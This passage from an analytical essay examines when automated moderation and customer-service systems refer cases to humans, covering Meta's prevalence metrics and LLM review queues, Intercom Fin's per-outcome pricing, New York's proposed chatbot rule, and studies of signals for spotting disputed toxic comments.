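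Facebook's main reply was that its critics should look at prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of hate speech. Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, made this argument in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, and conceded that the proactive rate, by then over 97%, "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Prevalence had fallen to about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000. Facebook's *Hate Speech* (2020) had put it at 0.10% to 0.11% for the third quarter of 2020. Rosen also objected to counting only removals, because showing doubtful posts to fewer people also reduces harm, and a lower threshold for deletion would remove posts by people describing or condemning the hatred they had experienced.

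Prevalence is a better measure than the proactive rate. Facebook estimates it by having samples of content labelled, so the estimate includes hateful posts that neither users nor software flagged. The samples serve much the same purpose as those U.S. Bank took from below its alert limits, and Facebook has published the results. Discouraging complaints improves the proactive rate but can't improve prevalence in the same way, and prevalence should rise if more hate speech stays in view as a result.

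For unsettled value questions, though, prevalence is an incomplete measure. A joke that Facebook wrongly deletes gets no more views, so it drops out of the measure. Posts that few people see also count for little. Ten thousand hateful comments with 50 views each count the same as one post with 500,000. A company that judges itself by prevalence therefore loses little by closing reports on posts with a small audience. The labels also don't record disagreement.

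### Higher thresholds since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta changed its moderation to allow more speech. It kept looking for illegal content and severe violations, but would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how it also switched off some error-prone systems, raised the confidence threshold for automated removals, and in some cases added layers of review. Meta said it made the changes because of the number of mistakes. It estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024, when it removed millions of items a day, had been wrong.

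Meta was therefore moving a threshold because of the consequences of errors, which is a sound reason. But the change also made the system depend more on user reports, which the 2019 note had treated as the most wasteful part of the work. Anything that makes reporting harder now matters more for mildly offensive posts, because Meta may not act on them until somebody complains.

Meta announced that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Some of this reduction would have happened without any gain in accuracy. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals, including those for hateful content and bullying, fell by as much as 50%, and removing half as many posts at the same error rate halves the number of mistakes.

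A fairer test is what Meta calls enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram worldwide. In the first half of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so precision has probably improved, but by less than a 75% drop in mistakes suggests.

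Missed violations did not rise much by Meta's measure. Prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation in early 2025, although bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. In the second quarter, Meta acknowledged that its changes to reduce mistakes had made violent and graphic content more common on Facebook, and it took steps to correct this. Meta could detect the increase only because it was measuring what its systems had missed.

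Meta also changed its hateful conduct rules to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it used to ban (Engadget, *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*). This makes the published figures harder to compare, because Meta no longer counts the newly allowed posts as missed violations.

### Language models in the review queue

Meta has revived the 2019 idea of ignoring benign reports, with much better software. In its first report for 2025, it wrote that it was using large language models to take posts out of the review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rules. Reviewers could then concentrate on content "more likely to violate". That is sensible if the aim is to find violations, but a trigger based on confidence can still miss posts that divide the public.

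Meta has also promised to keep people for the hardest cases. In December 2025 it planned to reduce human review in areas that are easy to automate and focus human expertise on "the most sensitive and difficult areas". When Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years, it kept a role for people in high-risk decisions such as account appeals and legal reports, according to OnMSFT. Similarly, it planned in 2025 to automate most product risk reviews, which check what harm a new feature might do, and leave novel and complex issues to people. Novelty is a good reason for referral, because a model can't have learned the answer from past decisions, but a person or system still has to notice that a case is new.

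According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people by June 2026. Meta wanted to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. It expected to save billions of dollars a year but disputed that cost was the motive. In Meta's tests since March, the models had made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. One insider said that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

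If the 90% is a forecast of what accurate models will make possible, thresholds based on accuracy will determine how many posts people review. But if it is a target that managers have to reach by December, they may have to lower the confidence at which a model decides alone, and the posts that lose human review will be the ones the model is least sure about. Meta's test results don't show whether it is a forecast or a target. The models learn from reviewers' past decisions, and they could have a lower error rate across all posts but a higher one on the few that people disagree about.

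Prevalence may also become a weaker check. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well, and that its next reports would reflect this. AI can label far larger samples than people can, which should make the estimates more precise. However, if the model that measures prevalence and the model that enforces the rules both miss the same hate speech, such as coded insults, measured prevalence will stay low. Having people label a modest sample would guard against that.

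Outside groups give a less favourable picture than Meta does. In January and February 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, used Instagram's ordinary reporting system to flag 253 accounts and posts it considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7% of them, or about 18, according to Israel National News. In June, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, had found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Campaigners may define hate more broadly than Meta's rules do, especially since the rules changed, so these results could reflect missed violations, a disagreement about what the rules should be, or both.

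## Customer service: AI agents paid for conversations that do not reach a human

Facebook and U.S. Bank saved a reviewer's wages on each case they did not send to a person. In customer service, where businesses buy AI agents to answer customers by chat, email or phone, some software vendors also earn a fee for each conversation that ends without a request for a human. Whether such a fee rewards good service depends on how the contract treats customers who give up.

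### What call centres count when a customer gives up

Call centres had ways of rewarding short and cheap conversations long before they had AI. Four measures are common:

| Measure | What it counts | Effect of a customer giving up on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Share of conversations that never reach an employee | Rises |
| Transfer rate | Share of conversations passed to an employee | Falls |
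| First-contact resolution | Share of problems solved without a second contact | Rises, if the centre treats silence as success |
| Handling time | Average time employees spend on a conversation | None, since no employee took part |

A manager would be pleased with the first three effects and wouldn't notice the fourth. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, points out that a containment figure counts abandoned problems together with solved ones. To tell them apart, the centre has to ask customers or check whether they come back.

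Reviewing the conversation can also miss customers who give up without getting help. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reproduces instructions for a language model that grades calls. One criterion passes any call in which the customer shows no dissatisfaction at the end, so a customer who politely gives up counts in the employee's favour. The instructions also have the model check separately whether the employee avoided helping, which should catch the worst cases.

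A customer who gives up on a phone call hangs up, but one who gives up on a text chat may give no signal. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020), which models written conversations at a telecommunications company, notes that customers can leave a contact centre's queue silently. The centre then has to guess from the length of the silence whether the customer is busy, satisfied or gone.

Giving up can also be very common. At the American call centres for food benefits studied in *Due Process on Hold* (2026), an average of 54.5% of callers hung up before anybody answered. The standard mathematical model of such a queue gives each caller a random amount of patience and removes the caller for good when it runs out. If 100 people call every hour and the staff can answer 45, the queue grows by 55 callers an hour until enough of them lose patience for it to stabilise. In the model, abandonment solves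 the staffing problem, but in practice people who still need food benefits will have to call again.

That figure is also a reason not to compare chatbots with an imaginary employee who answers immediately. A customer who would otherwise wait an hour on hold may well prefer an immediate answer from software, if the answer is right and the customer can still reach a human when it isn't.

### What Intercom charges for

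Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent called Fin. Clients pay by the outcome, with at most one charge per conversation. Under the current terms, set out in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the basic outcome is a resolution, which costs $0.99. A resolution is confirmed if the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Under Fin's published terms for clients who use it with another company's software, 24 hours of silence after the last answer is enough for an assumed resolution.

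Intercom states in its terms that it charges the client when a customer is frustrated with an answer and leaves. It deducts the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. It also doesn't charge if the customer stops replying after Fin asks a clarifying question instead of giving an answer.

When Fin passes a customer to a person, Intercom's charge depends on the reason. Intercom doesn't charge for an escalation, which happens when the customer asks for a human, Fin detects frustration, or Fin can't answer. It charges $0.99 for a Procedure handoff, which happens when Fin has followed instructions that the client wrote to end in a handoff. For example, a client might have Fin collect the order number and photographs of a damaged parcel and then pass the claim to an employee.

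Suppose that running a conversation costs Intercom 20 cents, an invented figure. Its payoff is then:

| How the conversation ends | Fee | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fin solves the problem | $0.99 | $0.79 |
| Customer gives up after an answer | $0.99 | $0.79 |
| Customer gives up after a clarifying question | $0 | −$0.20 |
| Fin hands over at the customer's request | $0 | −$0.20 |
| Fin hands over under a configured Procedure | $0.99 | $0.79 |

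Intercom earns 99 cents more when a customer gives up after an answer than when a customer asks for a person, whatever the true running cost.

Intercom now charges for more types of outcome than it did in April 2025, when a support engineer replying to a client on the company's forum listed only the two forms of resolution. The current terms add the Procedure handoff and, for clients who use Fin in sales, two more outcomes. Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin turns away a prospect who doesn't meet the client's criteria and $9.99 when Fin identifies one who does and sends them on, for instance to a call with the sales team.

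The wider definition partly removes a bias against referral, because Intercom no longer loses its fee when a client wants a person to finish the job. It also means that a billed "outcome" may involve a human. Intercom keeps a separate resolution rate, the share of conversations that Fin resolves without human involvement, and the new charges don't affect it.

### Which referrals the fee discourages

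The contract pays nothing when Fin refers a case to a person because it turns out to be hard. Suppose Fin guesses instead, and 20% of customers get the right answer, 30% give up and 50% ask for a person. Intercom then earns 99 cents in half of these conversations, an average of 49.5 cents per conversation, and three fifths of that money comes from customers who gave up. A gatekeeper in Shumsky and Pinker's model who gets a bonus for every customer who never reaches a specialist has the same incentive to attempt too much.

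The free clarifying question has a less obvious effect. Take 100 vague requests, again with invented figures:

| | Solved | Give up after an answer | Leave after the question | Ask for a person | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin answers at once | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | $69.30 |
| Fin asks a question first | 60 | 5 | 15 | 20 | $64.35 |

Asking a question before answering helps ten more customers but earns Intercom about $5 less, because 15 people leave at a point when Intercom doesn't charge if the customer stops replying. This exemption fairly protects clients from paying for unfinished conversations, but it also makes answering hastily slightly more profitable than asking first.

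Employees who notice a wrong answer face a similar problem. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025) comes from a company that makes photo equipment for museums and theme parks, which lose money while the equipment is broken. The company's staff often saw Fin give these customers a useless list of steps, and intervened. Intercom counted these conversations as resolved by Fin because the customer had not yet asked for a human. During a server failure, the staff helped a whole group of customers this way, and Intercom charged the company about a dollar for each. The staff could have avoided the charges by waiting for every customer to try the wrong steps and then ask for a person.

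According to bosbeest, Intercom defended the rule as protection against clients who might step in after every correct answer to avoid paying, which is a real risk for a vendor. Another Intercom engineer agreed in May 2025 that stepping in should count as good judgement and passed the complaint on internally. Under the current terms, however, Intercom still bills for a conversation if a client's employee joins after Fin has answered and before the customer has asked for more help. Sher also notes that some clients make customers fill in their details before they reach a person. If a customer asks for a person and then goes silent at that stage, the conversation still counts as resolved and the client pays.

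Intercom earns a fee only for referrals that the client planned in advance, and even then the fee depends on where the client writes the instruction. If a client tells Fin in a Procedure to pass every complaint about discrimination to an employee, each handoff costs $0.99. If the client writes the same instruction as a general escalation rule, the handoff is free. A careful client can therefore refer any contested subject it can name without paying Intercom. Nobody pays for the referral of a question that the client did not foresee. Unsettled value questions are often of this kind, since a client that had thought about the question would probably have written a policy on it.

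Intercom earns $9.99 when its AI agent, Fin, passes a promising buyer to a salesperson, but nothing when an angry customer asks for help and Fin passes them to a support employee. Nothing suggests that the buyer's question is harder. The fees differ because a salesperson's time brings in revenue and a support employee's time is a cost.

### An incentive is not evidence of suppression

The terms show which outcomes Intercom charges for, and the forum thread shows that one client paid for conversations its own staff had stepped in to fix. Neither gives any sign that Intercom has made Fin slower to hand conversations to humans in order to collect more fees, and none of the evidence here shows that any vendor has suppressed referrals.

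Some of Fin's design counters the incentive to avoid handovers. By default, Fin hands a conversation to a human, without charge, when the customer asks for a person or seems frustrated, and Sher advises clients to add escalation rules so that fewer frustrated customers leave unhelped. Clients can also read every conversation they paid for. A client that found hundreds of abandoned customers among its resolutions could cancel, and Intercom would lose far more than it had gained in extra fees. The threat of cancellation works best for failures a client can recognise. Among thousands of answers, a client is unlikely to notice a reasonable-sounding one to a question on which its own managers would have disagreed.

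Other ways of charging also have faults. A flat fee per conversation would give Intercom no financial reason to prefer answering over referring, but it would pay the same for a bad answer as for a good one. A fee per message would reward long conversations. Charging only for confirmed resolutions would stop Intercom earning money when customers simply stop replying, but many satisfied customers never confirm that their problem was solved, and Intercom would have a reason to keep asking them until they did.

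The evidence that people respond to such targets is better, and includes the fall in transfers after the American bank studied by Hathaway and colleagues introduced a new scorecard. With software, any similar effect would have to come from the vendor's decisions about training, instructions or thresholds. A client could look for one by contacting a random sample of customers whose conversations were assumed to be resolved and asking whether they got what they needed. If the share who said yes kept falling while the resolution rate rose, the client would have reason to suspect the threshold, though harder questions could produce the same pattern.

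### Rules that give customers a route to a person

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule that would require companies to offer customers the option of talking to a person and to give help in a "reasonable and timely manner" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). It would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service is wholly or almost wholly automated. Fines would start at $525 and reach $3,500 from the third violation. The city calls the rule the first of its kind in the country.

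The proposed rule would also make it a deceptive trade practice not to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system, even a phone menu, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. The city wants to end what it calls "doom loops", in which customers go round in circles without reaching anyone who can help. It set no starting date when it announced the plan. The comment period ran into December, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026).

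The rule is weaker in detail than in summary. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, described a duty to connect people to a human quickly when a chatbot can't fulfil their request. In Brinsa's reading of the draft, a business that offers no route to a person is presumed to be breaking the rule but may try to prove otherwise. The route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue with an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can offer a substitute, such as an email address or a promise to call back by a stated time.

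A business with too few employees could therefore comply and still leave customers waiting. That concession is reasonable for a small shop that can't staff a phone line at midnight, but how soon a person looks at the problem would still depend on staffing. According to an analysis published by the California Legislature, the California bill AB 1609 would require large businesses to make a good-faith effort to provide human service within 15 minutes of a call that a chatbot answers.

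New York's draft would also require businesses to compile figures at least once a year. Brinsa picks out two: how many automated conversations were resolved without a transfer, and how many involved a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure would reveal some of the cases in which the first overstates success. If a customer gives up on Monday evening and opens a new chat on Wednesday, Fin's terms count the first conversation as an assumed resolution on Tuesday evening, and the refund rule mentions only customers who return to the same conversation. The city's count would include Wednesday's chat as a repeat, but it would still miss a customer who phoned a week later or never came back.

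*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, Chatbots Behaving Badly's summary of the same article, says the required records have another gap. They would show whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received a substitute, but not whether the person then fixed anything. An employee without the authority to reverse a charge is of little use to someone disputing it. The gap matters most for disputes, where chatbots also seem to do worst. In a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, which the city cites according to Brinsa, customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved but only 17% of billing disputes.

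### When the customer does not know the question is contested

A right to demand a person helps customers who know they have a reason to use it, such as someone charged twice for the same order. Making it easy to reach a person also reduces the number of customers who give up, which earns the vendor a fee because the conversation never reached a human. When the question involves contested values, however, the customer may see nothing wrong with the AI's answer and so not ask for a person.

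Suppose a gym lets members pause their payments while they care for a sick relative. A member asks to pause while caring for the elderly neighbour who brought her up, and the chatbot replies that the policy covers only relatives. If the gym's managers saw the request, half of them might allow it because the policy was written for people in her position, and half might refuse because allowing it would mean having to judge every member's friendships. The member doesn't know this, so she assumes the answer is final, types "OK, thanks" and leaves. Under Fin's terms this would be a confirmed resolution, the kind with the best evidence, even though her reply shows only that she accepted the answer and not that the managers agree on it.

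For example, 50 of 1,000 conversations might raise an unsettled question. If customers can't tell which questions are unsettled, they will ask for a person equally often in both groups. If 20% ask, employees receive 190 plain questions and 10 unsettled ones. Precision is 5%, the same as random selection would achieve, and 40 unsettled questions never reach an employee. If customers with unsettled questions sense that something is open and ask twice as often, employees receive 20 of the 50 and precision rises to 9.5%, but they still miss the other 30.

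Only people in the conversation can use the right to reach a human. Suppose a host asks a holiday-rental site's chatbot whether he may turn away all guests under 25, and the chatbot says yes. The host is satisfied, so he has no reason to ask for a human. The guests he turns away might object strongly, but they took no part in the chat and may never learn that it happened.

Customers' requests for a person don't depend on the vendor's score, so a business could also study them to find kinds of question that its trigger misses, much as Facebook could learn from appeals. But customers differ in time, confidence and fluency, so the requests will over-represent people who are used to getting their way. The member with the sick neighbour would be easier to help if the chatbot told her that the policy doesn't mention neighbours and that a manager could decide. But it could only tell her this if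 it had recognised that the question was open, and it needs to make the same judgement to refer her itself.

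## Toxic comments: the signal that saves money is not the one that finds disagreement

Yadav used toxic comments to test two scores that might help a system recognise an open question. Using the score that identified the comments people disagree about saved almost no money, while the score that did save money was no better than chance at identifying them.

### Two signals from one call

Yadav's 142,658 comments come from Civil Comments, a public collection of about 1.8 million. A random sample would contain too few disputed comments, so 119,442 of the 142,658 come from a sample that over-represents comments 20% to 80% of raters called toxic.

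Yadav used a decision model, a cheap new kind of model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. He asked it ten yes/no questions about each comment. The main question was whether the comment was toxic. Six sub-questions covered severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexual content. The other three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. The vendor charges only for input, so ten questions cost about as much as one.

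The answers supply two possible referral signals:

- Closeness to 50%: 1 − |2p − 1|, where p is the model's probability that the comment is toxic. The signal is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain either way, so it is highest when the model is least confident.
- Indecision across the six sub-questions: the average entropy of the six answers. Entropy is also highest at 50% and zero at certainty.

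The two signals can differ widely on the same comment. If the model puts toxicity at 0.96, closeness to 50% is only 0.08, so the comment is unlikely to reach a reviewer. But the model's predictions may still be uncertain about whether the comment is an insult or an attack on someone's identity, which would make the sub-question signal high.

### Finding disputed comments

Yadav counted the quarter of comments with the most disagreement among raters as disputed, and scored each signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen disputed comment than for a randomly chosen other comment. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

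Closeness to 50% scored 0.46, and sub-question indecision scored 0.75. The model's answers barely changed when Yadav repeated the questions five times, so random variation doesn't explain the low score. The confidence of a simple word-based classifier trained on the same comments scored 0.70, much better than the decision model's 0.46.

A rough calculation shows what these scores would mean for a site that refers 6% of its comments. It assumes that the signal's values follow bell curves of equal width for disputed and other comments. With an AUROC of 0.75, about two thirds of the referred comments would be disputed. With an AUROC of 0.46, about a fifth would be, which is worse than the quarter expected if the site chose comments at random.

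The score depends on which sub-questions the model is asked. Indecision across the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets scored only 0.52, although the model often recognised the sarcasm in disputed comments. The number of questions doesn't explain the low score, because Yadav tried all 20 possible sets of three from the six toxicity questions, and every set scored higher.

### Cutting the cost

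For the second test, Yadav set a cost of 5 for leaving a toxic comment up, 1 for wrongly removing a harmless one and 0.5 for a human review. Yadav then used each signal to rank the comments for review, plotted the cost against the share of comments that the system decided alone, and used the area under that curve as the overall score, with a lower area being better.

| Order of review | Finding disputed comments (AUROC) | Cost (area) |
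|---|---|---|
| Main answer closest to 50% first | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Most undecided sub-questions first | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Ideal order for cost | not applicable | 0.417 |

The ranking reverses for savings. Sub-question indecision was much better at finding disputed comments, but it saves hardly more than choosing at random. The 0.504 covers only about a third of the distance from random to ideal, so Yadav's description of it as close to the ideal is generous.

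### Why the cost rule passes over an even split

The prices explain most of the reversal. Let q be the share of raters who call a comment toxic, and treat it, as Yadav does, as the probability that the comment is toxic. Leaving the comment up then costs 5q on average, and removing it costs 1 − q. The system takes the cheaper action, so a review, which Yadav assumes settles the matter, saves

min(5q, 1 − q) − 0.5

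| Raters who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| One sixth | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 3.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 |

If half the raters call a comment toxic, the system should remove it. A wrongful removal costs 1 and happens half the time, so the expected cost is 0.5, the same as a review. If a sixth of the raters call it toxic, removing it and leaving it up each have an expected cost of 0.83, so a review saves 0.33. The cost rule therefore refers comments on which five in six raters agree before comments on which raters split evenly.

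This happens because the two kinds of error have different costs. If they cost the same, the most disputed comments would also be the most expensive to decide automatically, and one signal could serve both aims. When leaving up a toxic comment costs five times as much as a wrongful removal, the most expensive comments are those that a sixth of raters call toxic. At ten times, they are those that an eleventh call toxic. Of the 15 cost combinations Yadav tried, using closeness to 50% was cheaper in all 12 where leaving up a toxic comment cost at least three times as much as a wrongful removal. Using sub-question indecision was cheaper only where leaving one up cost twice as much.

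Like the general cost rule, this one puts no value on who decides unless the deployer adds a penalty for letting software settle a disputed comment. The penalty could rise with disagreement, and one convenient measure of that comes from Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*:

d = 1 − 2 × |q − 0.5|

The value of d is 1 for an even split and 1/3 when a sixth of raters call the comment toxic. With a penalty of v × d, reviewing the evenly split comment saves v and reviewing the other saves 0.33 + v/3, so the savings are equal when v is 0.5. So if having a person decide an evenly split comment is worth more to the deployer than the price of one review, the evenly split comments should go to reviewers first.

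A deployer can therefore account for the value of human authority and still compare costs. But the deployer is never billed for v. A team that has to spend less on review, as was expected in Facebook's 2019 note, will probably leave v at zero and choose the signal that saves the most money.

### An accident of miscalibration

Choosing comments for review by how close the model's probability is to 50% saves money because the model greatly overestimates toxicity. When it gives a comment a 50% probability of being toxic, only about 24% of raters would call the comment toxic. That is not far from one sixth, the share at which a review saves the most. The comments the model is unsure about therefore happen to be among those most worth reviewing.

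Yadav confirmed this by correcting the probabilities to match the raters. Ranking comments by how close their corrected probability was to 50% gave an area of 0.554, slightly worse than random. Ranking them by decision risk, which is the expected cost of whichever automatic action has the lower expected cost, gave 0.505, nearly the same as ranking by uncorrected confidence. A deployer who improves the model's calibration but keeps the same referral rule could therefore lose the whole saving. To cut costs, the deployer should compute decision risk directly instead of relying on two errors to cancel out.

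### Models whose confidence does track disagreement

It would be wrong to conclude that a model's confidence never reflects human disagreement. Yadav compared several systems on 435 comments that all of them had scored:

| System | Its own confidence | Indecision across sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| The cheap decision model | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general language model | 0.58 | 0.66 |
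| Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Detoxify, version trained on Civil Comments | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Detoxify, version trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The figures are AUROCs for finding disputed comments. All three specialist classifiers do better with their own confidence than with sub-questions. Perspective and one version of Detoxify had an advantage because they were trained on comments from the same collection, but the Detoxify version trained on Wikipedia still beat both general models. The decision model gains only 0.05 from sub-questions here, compared with 0.29 on the full set, so the large gain there depends partly on which comments are in the sample.

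Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, report more evidence in favour of referring cases based on confidence. They tested four small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four collections of moderated text. All four models became less certain as annotators disagreed more. However, when a model chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. A trigger based on confidence would tend to leave those cases with the system, although no annotator had agreed with it.

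On another task, confidence was not a useful guide to human disagreement, even in much stronger models. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) took 498 requests that five people had each rated for politeness from 1 to 25, and compared the spread of those ratings with the stated confidence of six models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. No correlation exceeded 0.14. The only two that were statistically significant were in the wrong direction, with the models slightly more confident when people disagreed more. Reasonable people differ about politeness, as they do about toxicity, though rating politeness is not a moderation decision.

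Opus 5 had the best-calibrated confidence of the 19 language models in Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison, so good calibration doesn't solve the problem. When a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time, but "right" again means matching a single agreed label, however divided the raters were.

Training can change what a model's confidence measures. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, reward a model for stating a confidence that matches the split among raters. If three of five people call a post offensive, a model that chooses "offensive" with 0.6 confidence gets the full calibration reward of 1, and one that states 0.95 gets 0.65. They report that the model then matched human disagreement better without getting worse at predicting the majority label. They blame the usual overconfidence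 on training with majority labels, which treat a 3–2 vote like a unanimous one. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yadav's word-based classifier learned from majority labels alone and its confidence still scored 0.70.

### Other ways to find a dispute

Yadav repeated the test on 7,599 comments from Measuring Hate Speech, a collection from different platforms, and the sub-question signal fell to 0.52. Yadav attributes this to the six questions, which suit arguments about toxicity but not about hate speech. That is plausible, since the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets had failed on the original comments too. But if so, a deployer can't tell whether a set of sub-questions works without collecting human ratings to check it against.

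Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, did better on 1,000 items from the same collection. They ran five copies of a small language model, GPT-5.4-Nano, each with instructions to stress a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove the item and gave its reasons. Wawer and Chudziak then measured how well various signals found the quarter of items with the most disagreement among human annotators:

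| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence of one copy | 0.61 |
| Agreement among ten repeated answers from one copy | 0.64 |
| How evenly the five copies vote | 0.66 |
| How much their reasons differ | 0.68 |
| Combined pattern of votes and reasons | 0.72 |
| Classifier trained on 200 items with human ratings | 0.73 |

The combined pattern singles out items on which the copies give similar reasons but reach different verdicts. One example is a post accusing "these people" of destroying everything "we" built. The copies noticed the same features, but those concerned with harm and community norms voted to remove the post, while those concerned with free expression and the law voted to keep it. Human annotators were also strongly divided. The post doesn't make clear who "these people" are, and Wawer and Chudziak admit that this missing context may explain the human split just as well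 as a conflict of values does.

The method suits a limited number of reviewers better than a simple vote does. The copies split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 items, so referring every split would send reviewers most of the material. The copies split but gave similar reasons on only 127 items, and average human disagreement on those was the highest of any group, at 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1.

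People can disagree about an item even when the copies agree. On 41 items, the copies gave similar reasons and at least four of the five reached the same verdict, yet human disagreement averaged 0.59. Wawer and Chudziak call this group candidates for automatic decisions. A site that let the system decide such items would probably miss some real disputes, though 41 items is a small sample. The method also requires five model responses for each item, and its advantage disappears when all five copies get the same instructions.

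Another option is to compare different models' labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with each other much more on texts that divide human coders. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), however, which labelled conversations on a site for software developers, a second model disagreed with the first on 87 of 898 conversations, but those 87 included few of the first model's mistakes. Together the two results resemble Yadav's, since a signal that finds disputes can be poor at finding errors.

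The GitHub study also shows that sub-questions can be good for finding errors, not only disagreement. The model scored each conversation on eight categories, and a classifier trained on those scores caught 69% of the model's mistakes. A threshold on stated confidence flagged only 15 conversations and missed most of the mistakes. Yadav averaged the indecision across sub-questions, whereas this classifier learned which combinations of scores went with a mistake. A deployer therefore has to test a signal for the purpose it will serve.

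### What a split among raters measures

All of these tests use disagreement among raters as a proxy for how unsettled a comment is, but part of that disagreement is chance. If the public is evenly divided on a comment, three randomly chosen raters will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. If only 10% of the public would call a comment toxic, three raters will be split 27% of the time. Villate-Castillo and colleagues cite advice to use at least 12 to 15 raters for each item. When they kept only the Civil Comments entries with ten or more raters, fewer than 400,000 of about 2 million remained.

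Some splits also come from raters' mistakes, which Yadav's data can't separate from real disagreement. But not all disagreement is noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judging whether one sentence followed from another kept disagreeing as the researchers collected more ratings.

More raters don't guarantee that every group's view counts, either. In most of Lai and colleagues' comparisons, the models' judgements were least like those of young men from sub-Saharan Africa, even though these men were the largest group of annotators in the data. If that group objects to a comment and most other raters don't, the result looks like a small minority, so a trigger based on even splits would miss the objection, however strongly the group held it.

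Even a perfect measure of public disagreement would not show whether a case is unsettled, because the raters have no authority over the site's rules. They judged whether a comment was toxic, not whether the site should remove it. Half of them might call a rude joke toxic while nearly all agreed that it should stay up. They might also agree on whether a comment is toxic when the site's policy doesn't cover it.

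Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, look for such gaps directly. Their system lets the model flag a case as lacking evidence, for instance because a video has no transcript, or as not covered by the policy. They suggest sending cases that lack evidence to senior reviewers and using those the policy doesn't cover to improve it. The flag for a policy gap is closer to unsettledness than a split among raters is, because it concerns the rules themselves.

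The decision to refer a post still depends on cost. Bachar and colleagues estimate the cost of an error from the customers the business would lose, and set the price of a review at about 64% of that cost. By the general cost rule, a review is worthwhile only if the model has less than a 36% chance of being right, so a post with a 50% chance would stay with the system. Even if the model flagged a gap in the policy, the system could still decide the case without human review, unless the deployer required referral for such gaps whatever the cost.

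## AI systems trained or prompted to meet a workload target

A language model agent can decide when to refer a case without giving its deployer a score to compare with a threshold. Its choices still imply a threshold, which differs widely between models even when nobody has set a target.

### The thresholds models start with

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured these implicit thresholds in eight models, two from each of four families. Besides the driving dilemmas, they used four sets of recorded human decisions: whether guests kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

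In each test, the model read a case together with a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or refer the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a line to the referral rates at different levels of predictability and took the implicit threshold to be the accuracy at which the model would refer half the cases.

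| Family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56%; 397B: 81% |
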